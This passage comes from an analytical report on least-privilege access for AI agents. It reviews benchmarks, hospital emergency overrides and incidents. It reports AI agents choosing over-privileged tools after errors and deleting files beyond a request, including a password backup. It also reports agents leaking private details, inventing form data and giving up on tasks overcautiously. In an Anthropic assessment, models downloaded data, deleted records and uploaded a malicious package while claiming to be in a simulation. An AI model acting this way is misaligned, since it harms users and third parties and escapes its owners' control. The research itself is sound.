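Leaving the choice to the agent isn't a good solution either. Six leading models chose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was better on at least one of the four measures and no worse on the others. Consistently choosing minimal grants therefore doesn't ensure that a model chooses well. The study recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

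That person also needs to know which harm to avoid first. The retailer might choose "payments" if it could cap the refunds. A cap would limit the loss, but nobody can take back a leaked salary list.

Every task came with an exact list of the operations it required, so these results don't show that a task's access needs can't be predicted. The conflict comes from how vendors bundle permissions. A vendor could remove the conflict by offering a permission that covers only what the two competing ones have in common. The retailer can do this in its own database, where it sets its own limits on tables, rows and fields.

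Listing the required operations is harder when an agent can do the same task in several ways. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks that tests whether models can predict what access they will need. Before starting a task, the model has to state which files it needs to read, change or run. According to Tu and Tu's summary of the result, leading models both left out access the task needed and included access it didn't.

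### What restriction costs

Wrong predictions matter less if an agent can work around a missing permission. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Boundary-Bench, software that adds security limits to existing tests of coding agents. They ran 12 agents, each a different model, on 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a server. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

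The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when it got an ordinary error, such as a refused connection or a folder it couldn't write to.

| Level | Administrator rights | Files | Network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | No added limits | Open | 72.5% |
| Non-root | No | No added limits | Open | 66.9% |
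| NIST-derived high | No, and no way to regain them | Read-only outside a small workspace | 205 approved domains | 65.1% |

The success rates cover the 82 tasks that were still possible at the strictest level. Six of the other seven required writing to a place that had become read-only, and the seventh required a file from a blocked website. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for about three quarters of the loss.

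Across all 89 tasks, the strictest level lowered the success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21%.

These losses are slightly overstated, because some tests were designed for agents with broad access. In one task, agents built a database program in their permitted workspace, but the test looked for it only where an administrator would have installed it, so no attempt passed. After Davidovich and colleagues made the test check the workspace too, 80.6% of attempts passed.

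The experiment gives some support to the view that needed access is predictable. Each task comes with a reference solution written by people. Davidovich and colleagues ran these solutions under the strictest limits, and 50 still worked. On those 50 tasks, the agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that were possible but needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Running the reference solutions, which anyone could do before starting an agent, therefore identified the tasks where most of the harm would occur.

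But the same check would have overstated what the tasks needed. The reference solution failed on 39 tasks, but 32 of those could still be done another way, though often at high cost. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to compile one program, the limits barely changed its success rate but nearly tripled the median cost, mostly because it had to rebuild missing tools. Whether an agent needs a permission can therefore depend on how much its owner is willing to pay to do without it.

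The results don't transfer directly to the refund agent, whose limits are mainly on reading. Boundary-Bench restricts where an agent can write and which websites it can reach, but the agent can read files across the machine. Boundary-Bench also applies the same policy to every task. An owner who fitted the limits to the work would probably lose less, and agents that knew the limits beforehand might too.

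Noyan's classifier withheld a needed permission on 21% of tasks, while limiting each role to the tools Luo and colleagues chose by removal testing lowered success only from 79.4% to 78.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable because Noyan compared predicted permissions with a list and didn't run the tasks, so an agent might have completed some of them without the missing permission. Luo and colleagues did run the tasks, after choosing each role's tools through experiments on the same benchmarks.

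Luo and colleagues also estimated that success would have been 79.0% if every task had received the right role. Most of the small drop in success would therefore come from guessing the role from the task's description, not from removing tools, though differences this small could be due to chance. The evidence so far suggests that limiting access to what familiar tasks need reduces success only slightly, and that predicting what a new task needs from its description is much less reliable.

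### How hospitals handle unpredictable needs

Hospitals have tried for decades to work out which records their staff need. In *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, Evered and Bogeholz (2004) tried to give each user of one small system only the access they needed, and even there the rules became very complex. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to match to strict rules, so clinicians need a way around those rules in an emergency.

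The usual solution is an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass". When the system blocks a record, the clinician can give a reason and open it anyway, and the system logs the access for later review. A doctor treating an unconscious patient doesn't have to wait for an administrator, and staff who misuse the override risk being caught.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system and found that overrides of access controls were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access to records, and about half of 100,000 patient records had been opened this way.

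Portuguese law lets only certain specialists see genetic test reports, so a hospital in Porto drew up a list of authorised staff. From May 2009, anyone not on the list who tried to open a report saw a warning and had to choose or write a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied the log up to the end of 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*.

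| Who tried to open a genetic report | Attempts | Opened it | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised staff | 567 | 567 | 0 |
| Other staff | 5,608 | 3,071 | 2,537 |

Staff outside the authorised group made 84% of the successful accesses. When they wrote their own reason, the most common (52% of cases) was that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test.

It isn't hard to predict that a doctor who orders a test will want to see the result, so the hospital's case doesn't prove that nobody can predict who will need a record. The hospital's list named people, but their need for a record depended on their connection to the patient. For this reason, the 2009 thesis recommends basing access on the process of care. The retailer would do something similar if it opened the disputed payments lookup only when a payment record showed a dispute.

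The 2,537 abandoned attempts are harder to interpret. Some people may have decided that they had no good reason to look. But in 93% of these attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some users may have thought the warning was a mistake and started again.

Reviewing access afterwards often fails because there is too much to check and the recorded reasons give too little information. Rostad and Edsberg judged that auditing their hospital's log for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons in it were uninformative. In Porto, one of the heaviest users of the override gave the same reason all 131 times, that they belonged to the authorised group. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study from Norway, found that a large hospital couldn't check every override and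 that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

Overriding can also become a habit. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, found frequent overrides when nothing was urgent, partly because nurses were trying to avoid queues.

The logs can still help a hospital improve its rules. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons showed how to meet some needs without an override. *Experience-based access management* proposes using logs to find where the access a system allows differs from the access that professional and legal standards would support.

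### Whether agents should have an emergency override

Hospitals accept the risks of overrides because a delay could kill a patient. The refund agent handles no such emergencies. If it lacks the data to decide a claim, it can pass the claim to a clerk, and the customer waits a day.

An override would also be less safe with an agent than with a doctor. The risk of losing their job can deter a doctor from looking up a neighbour's records, but an agent faces no such risk. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any request, and an attacker could supply one in text hidden in a return form. If the agent then sent the attacker what it had read, a review the next morning would be too late to prevent the leak. The refund agent should therefore have no override of its own.

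Some agents do work that can't wait, such as restarting a hospital's servers at three in the morning. Their owners could list some extra permissions in advance and let the agent use them for one incident. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system of this kind for coding agents. The task's rules list the extra access the agent may request. PORTICO grants the access for one part of the work, removes it afterward, and rejects any later attempt to use the old grant. Unlike a doctor's override, this covers only needs that somebody foresaw, so the agent would still have to wake a person for anything else.

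Someone would have to review each use. This should probably be the person responsible for the data, because the agent's developer has an incentive to approve anything that keeps it running. For the table of disputed payments, the reviewer might be someone in the finance department, who would decide whether the access was justified and whether the policy needs a new rule. An immediate alert would be better than a monthly report because the reviewer could still stop the agent.

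Reviewing overrides works only if they are rare. Suppose an agent handled 10,000 tasks a year and each override took five minutes to review. If the agent used its override on 1% of tasks, the reviews would take about eight hours a year. At 50%, they would take more than 400 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving overrides without reading them. The owner could set a limit, such as three overrides a week, after which the agent has to stop and ask.

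### What to measure

The most useful missing figure is how often limits wrongly refuse access to agents doing real work. The losses measured so far all come from invented tasks or benchmarks. Surapani and colleagues say tests of least privilege should report wrongly refused access, the burden on users and added delay, as well as how many attacks the limits prevent.

An owner could begin with the "observe-only" mode Noyan describes, in which the system records what it would have refused but lets the agent continue. The retailer could run its role policy this way for a few months, and a clerk could check a sample of the records to see which refusals would have mattered.

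This would overstate the agent's needs, because an agent with broad access has no reason to look for a way to work with less. The retailer could then enforce the policy on a random half of claims and compare the decisions with those on the other half. It would have to check whether the decisions were right as well as count errors and abandoned claims. In the Boundary-Bench tests, the limits mainly caused wrong solutions and attempts that ran out of time, while the share of attempts that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

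Even a good result could miss rare needs. If the retailer checked 2,500 claims and found no wrongful refusals, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.12%. That rate would still allow up to about 12 wrongful refusals a year, six times the number of disputed claims, so disputes would need a separate test.

Settling the dispute over prediction also requires tracking agents' needs over time. Researchers could write policies for several kinds of agent at launch, leave them unchanged for a year, and count how many tasks each month needed something the policy didn't allow. If the number stayed near zero for refund agents, their needs could be known in advance. If it rose slowly, owners could keep up by reviewing logs and repeating removal tests. If office assistants needed different things every month, and last month's records didn't help predict them, supporters of broad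 access would be right about those agents.

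## What agents do with access they do not need

Suppose the refund agent could read all 40 tables but, left to itself, opened only the five it needs. Access to the other 35 would then be dangerous only if someone misled the agent or stole its credential. Supporters of broad access can hope that capable agents will behave this way, just as a good employee leaves colleagues' files alone. Supporters of narrow access expect agents to use whatever helps them finish a task, so access to the extra tables could lead to harm even if every customer were honest.

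The risk of attack is reason enough to narrow the refund agent's access, because it reads text from strangers all day. Limiting agents' tools sharply reduced successful attacks in Luo and colleagues' tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that carefully crafted injected instructions made agents misuse their tools in 84.8% of cases. But some agents, such as one that prepares monthly sales reports, work only with their own company's data. If that agent would never open the payroll table, its owner would gain much less from removing its access to that table.

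### Choosing a more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three standard and three with broader powers, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and logs it, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

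The agent has five turns. Each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a failed connection, the first time the agent calls it. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried every standard one.

Six of the 11 models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an error. It started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

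In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% and 8% of scenarios with the errors switched off, but moved to one too early in 63% and 57% with the errors on.

The original measure does not count an agent's use of a powerful tool after it has tried all three standard ones. But every standard tool works on the second attempt, so the agent never needs a powerful one. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted the scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point. They compared the default instructions with an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level first. In a further test, they labeled each tool by how powerful it was.

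| Model | Default | Told to use least privilege | Told, and shown labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The instruction reduced the use of powerful tools by most of these models, but three of the five still used one in more than half of the scenarios. DeepSeek's rate rose slightly, though it also completed many more tasks (86%, up from 67%). Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. By default, it tried one standard tool and then used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before using a powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

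Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, got three errors and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. As a result, it completed only 20% of tasks by default and 32% with the instruction. An owner might prefer this to an agent that uses powerful tools to get past errors, but someone would have to finish the remaining tasks.

Real tools don't fail on every first call, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a working agent would choose more power than it needs. The harm is also hypothetical, because the simulated tools only report success. But in the experiments, several models used excess access without any attacker, and errors made this much more likely.

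The refund agent could have the same problem if its order lookup timed out and it had a tool for general database queries. It might then find the order with a query that also returned other customers' rows. The retailer could make this less likely by having its code retry failed lookups automatically. The role policy already forbids the query tool, and removing it would prevent the problem.

General safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than they need. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It worked well for that purpose on two small models, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A request to update a manager's name is harmless, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it which tool to use for the update.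 Training aimed directly at tool choice did better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also use its access for things outside its task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 scenarios in which the user makes a harmless request that the agent can fulfil without overstepping. They ran about 7,500 tests on four coding agents, using six language models.

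In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only backup of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

Qu and colleagues counted a run as overeager if the agent went beyond the request by changing the system or reading a sensitive file. The table shows the rates for the three models they tested in all four agents.

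| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The software around the model affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues, while the other three agents had more permissive settings. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

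Agents also overstepped less often when the request stated what they were allowed to do. In a separate set of 76 scenarios in Claude Code, stating these limits reduced the rate from 15.8% of runs to 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 17.1% to zero for GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller in the main set of scenarios, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Permission checkers also made fewer mistakes when the user had stated the limits.

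These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person checked a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the software had flagged were fine. The researchers also put a trap in every scenario, whereas an ordinary folder may contain nothing that an agent could mistake for rubbish. Serious cases do happen, though, such as the coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backup.

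Narrower access would prevent only some of these mistakes. An agent that can't reach the production database can't delete it. But the password backup is in the folder the user asked the agent to tidy, so the agent needs permission to delete files there. To protect the backup, either someone who knows the file matters would have to write a rule for it, or the agent would have to ask the user to confirm before deleting anything. The refund agent could also make a bad decision using only the five tables it needs.

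### Passing on what it knows

Reading an unnecessary record does less harm if the agent doesn't share the contents. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested how much private information agents include when they call outside tools. They gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as a request for the weather near a named cancer hospital. The weather service needs only the city, but an agent may send it the hospital's full name and address.

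Under the default instructions, 81% to 88% of tool calls included at least one unnecessary private detail. When someone wanted to email a manager to ask for a day off, all three models mentioned the person's severe anxiety and panic attacks. The models sent 35% to 41% of the unnecessary details available to them.

Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share of calls that included an unnecessary detail to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, and 20 requests is a small sample. The details came from the users' own messages, so the study doesn't show agents using access they shouldn't have. It suggests that an agent won't reliably withhold what is already in its context, which makes it more dangerous for the agent to read data it doesn't need.

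Li and Xu then built software that rewrites tool calls before they leave. It gives each call a privacy cost:

privacy cost = sum, over all unnecessary private details, of sensitivity × exposure

Sensitivity scores range from 1 to 4. Exposure depends on who receives the call, from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. A hospital's name scores 4 for sensitivity because it can suggest an illness, and its street address and postcode score 3 each. Sending all three to an outside weather service therefore gives a total score of 10. After the software replaces them with "New York, NY", the total score is zero.

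The software reduced the total privacy cost of live calls from three models by 81% to 92%, counting only details it had detected. In a test of 20 rewritten calls, four failed because the software had removed an address that a map service needed. A filter like this could still make an agent with broad access safer.

### Looking for missing information

An agent is most likely to go beyond the data it was given when that data is incomplete. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents that fill in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. In most tests, the user prepared a summary containing the information the agent was meant to use. The agent could also reach more sensitive material, such as the user's other documents or a logged-in shopping account.

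The researchers then left one required detail out of the summary. Many of the agents searched the sensitive material for it, where a person might have left the field blank or asked. These agents also read information unrelated to the form and often submitted some of it in optional fields.

The website was partly to blame because, in the main tests, its operator had designed the form to encourage people to share more than necessary, though without hidden instructions or prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues also tested an honest version. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

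| What the agent received | Website | Tasks completed | Completed with no unnecessary disclosure | Completed tasks with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete summary | Honest | 83.3% | 83.3% | None |
| All the material, no summary | Honest | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Complete summary | Manipulative | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Incomplete summary | Manipulative | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| Incomplete summary and strict instructions | Manipulative | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

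The top row is the best evidence here that agents can leave access they don't need unused. These agents could have opened the sensitive material, but they disclosed nothing unnecessary when they had everything the form required and nobody encouraged them to share more. Six models in four situations are too few to rule out rare failures.

In the second row, the website was just as honest, but the agents had to find the information themselves among all the user's documents. In about half of the tasks they completed, they disclosed something the form didn't require. Some of these disclosures were fairly ordinary, such as a relative's contact details on a medical form, though the relative hadn't agreed to it. The agents shared much less when they started from a complete summary.

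The strict instructions in the bottom row told agents which sources to use, and to leave a field blank if those sources didn't contain the answer. Cheong and colleagues write in their introduction that unnecessary disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under these instructions, but the figure in their detailed results is about 22%. Agents completed 29.8% of all tasks, and completed 23.3% of all tasks without unnecessary disclosure. The 77% seems to be the share of all attempts that either failed or were completed with an unnecessary disclosure, and most of those failed.

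The instructions greatly reduced disclosure, but fewer tasks succeeded. In the travel task, for example, two models withheld so much that they entered "N/A" in required fields. Agents given the medical form disclosed nothing unnecessary, but they still opened many of the sensitive documents, and a prompt injection could then have exposed their contents.

A final check before submission worked better. A separate model compared the completed form with the summary and cleared any optional field whose contents came from somewhere else. This cut a combined score for the amount and sensitivity of disclosed information from 32.4% to 1.2%, while the success rate stayed at 65%. The check doesn't stop an agent from reading sensitive material. It also doesn't clear required fields, so GPT-5.4 sometimes still disclosed private details in them.

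Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege isn't enough to protect users. But in their tests it was only an instruction, and the agent could still access the sensitive sources. If the browser hadn't been logged in to the shopping account, the agent couldn't have copied anything from it. The return would then have failed unless the user supplied the missing detail, either after noticing the gap or because the agent asked.

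Agents also don't always search for information they lack. When the job application required an email address that wasn't in the summary, three models made one up in every run. This disclosed nothing, but the application failed. If a customer left out an order number, the refund agent might search the database for the customer's name, invent a number or ask. The retailer would want it to ask, but if it searched instead, limiting its access to that customer's records would make the search harmless.

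### Incidents on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of an error in the test setup. Nobody outside had tricked them, so the incidents show what agents did with access they had received by mistake.

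In a test involving a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the test, partly because it could reach the company's systems. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

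Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In replays, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most replays it continued.

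These models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't establish how often agents with excess access misuse it, because the scan doesn't show how many of the other runs had access they could have misused.

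Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. Training may also help. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

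Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes smaller lapses, in which models exploited various mistakes in the set-up of their isolated test environments without compromising any outside system. In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it continued to work on the models' behaviour.

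Incidents at one AI company can't show whether excess access causes more harm in general. A 2026 survey by Teleport, which sells software for managing access, suggests it might. In the survey, 76% of firms with over-privileged AI had had an incident, compared with 17% of other firms.

The difference is large, but access may not explain it. Firms that use AI heavily probably have more agents, so they have more chances for both an incident and a badly set permission. Suppose every agent has a 6% chance of causing an incident each year, whatever its access. A firm with 23 agents would have a 76% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with three agents would have a 17% chance. The survey's result could appear even if narrowing access had no effect on incidents.

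An incident can also lead a firm to report excess access, because a security team that investigates a leak is likely to find it. A firm that has never looked may honestly report neither incidents nor excess access. Careless firms may have weak passwords, poor monitoring and untested software as well as broad access. The figures are consistent with excess access causing many incidents, but they can't separate its effect from these other factors.

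### Evidence that would settle the question

A fair test would give the same honest tasks to two copies of the refund agent in the retailer's test database, one with access to all 40 tables and the other with access to only the five in its role. Both would use the same model and instructions. The retailer would record which tables each copy opened, what it sent to customers and whether it decided each claim correctly.

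The test should also include claims where something goes wrong, because that seems to be when agents mostly overreach. Some claims should leave out the order number, and some lookups should fail once before they work. The retailer should base the number of failures on its own records, or the test would exaggerate the problem, as the simulated scenarios probably do. It could then repeat the test with malicious claims to see how much of the danger comes from attackers.

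The test would have to be large to detect rare harm. If the copy with broad access sent out somebody else's data in one claim out of 1,000, or about ten times a year, the retailer would need to test about 3,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

To test an agent that already has broad access, the retailer could also add invented customers to tables the agent has no reason to open. If one of their names appeared in a reply, a query or a courier request, the agent must have read the table containing that name and passed on what it found. The invented records would not put real customers' data at risk, but the agent's access to the real records would remain a risk during the test.

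A firm with 400 agents could measure how narrower access affects incidents across the company by narrowing access for 200 agents, chosen at random, and waiting six months before narrowing the rest. It would compare incidents per agent between the two groups, including jobs that failed because an agent lacked access. Choosing at random within one firm would avoid most of the problems with the Teleport survey, because both groups would have the same security team.

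The case for broad access would be much stronger if tests showed that agents with extra access did no more harm on honest tasks than agents without it, across several kinds of work and when tools failed. Narrowing access would then be worthwhile mainly for agents that read text from outsiders or hold credentials that someone could steal. If the agents opened the extra data but never passed it on, owners could put more effort into checking what data the agents send out. As with removal tests, owners would need to repeat these tests whenever they changed the model.
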